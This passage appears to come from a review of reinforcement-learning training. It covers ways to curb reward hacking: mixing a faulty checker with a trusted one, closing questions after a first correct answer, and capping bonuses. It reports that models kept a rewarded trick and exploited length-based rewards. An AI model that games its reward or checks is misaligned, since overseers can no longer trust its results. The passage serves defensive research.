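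Another option is to use a trusted check for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps repaired most of the damage when the fault had only stopped the model from improving, but they needed it every second step when the fault had destroyed performance. The models usually kept the rewarded trick and also learned to do the arithmetic. For an agent, the trusted check could be the simulator's record of success, and for captions it could be human labels on a small share of the outputs.

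Limiting the available reward makes shortcuts less attractive. One way is to close each question after the first right answer, as Carta and colleagues do. This prevents repeated rewards for the same question but doesn't prevent an early guess, so it works best with a threshold high enough to block guesses. Another way is to cap the total bonus.

Captioning models need a different limit, such as the brevity reward in *CapRL++*. Such limits can lead a model to exploit the reward in other ways, as a length-based reward did in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, so the tests need repeating after every fix.
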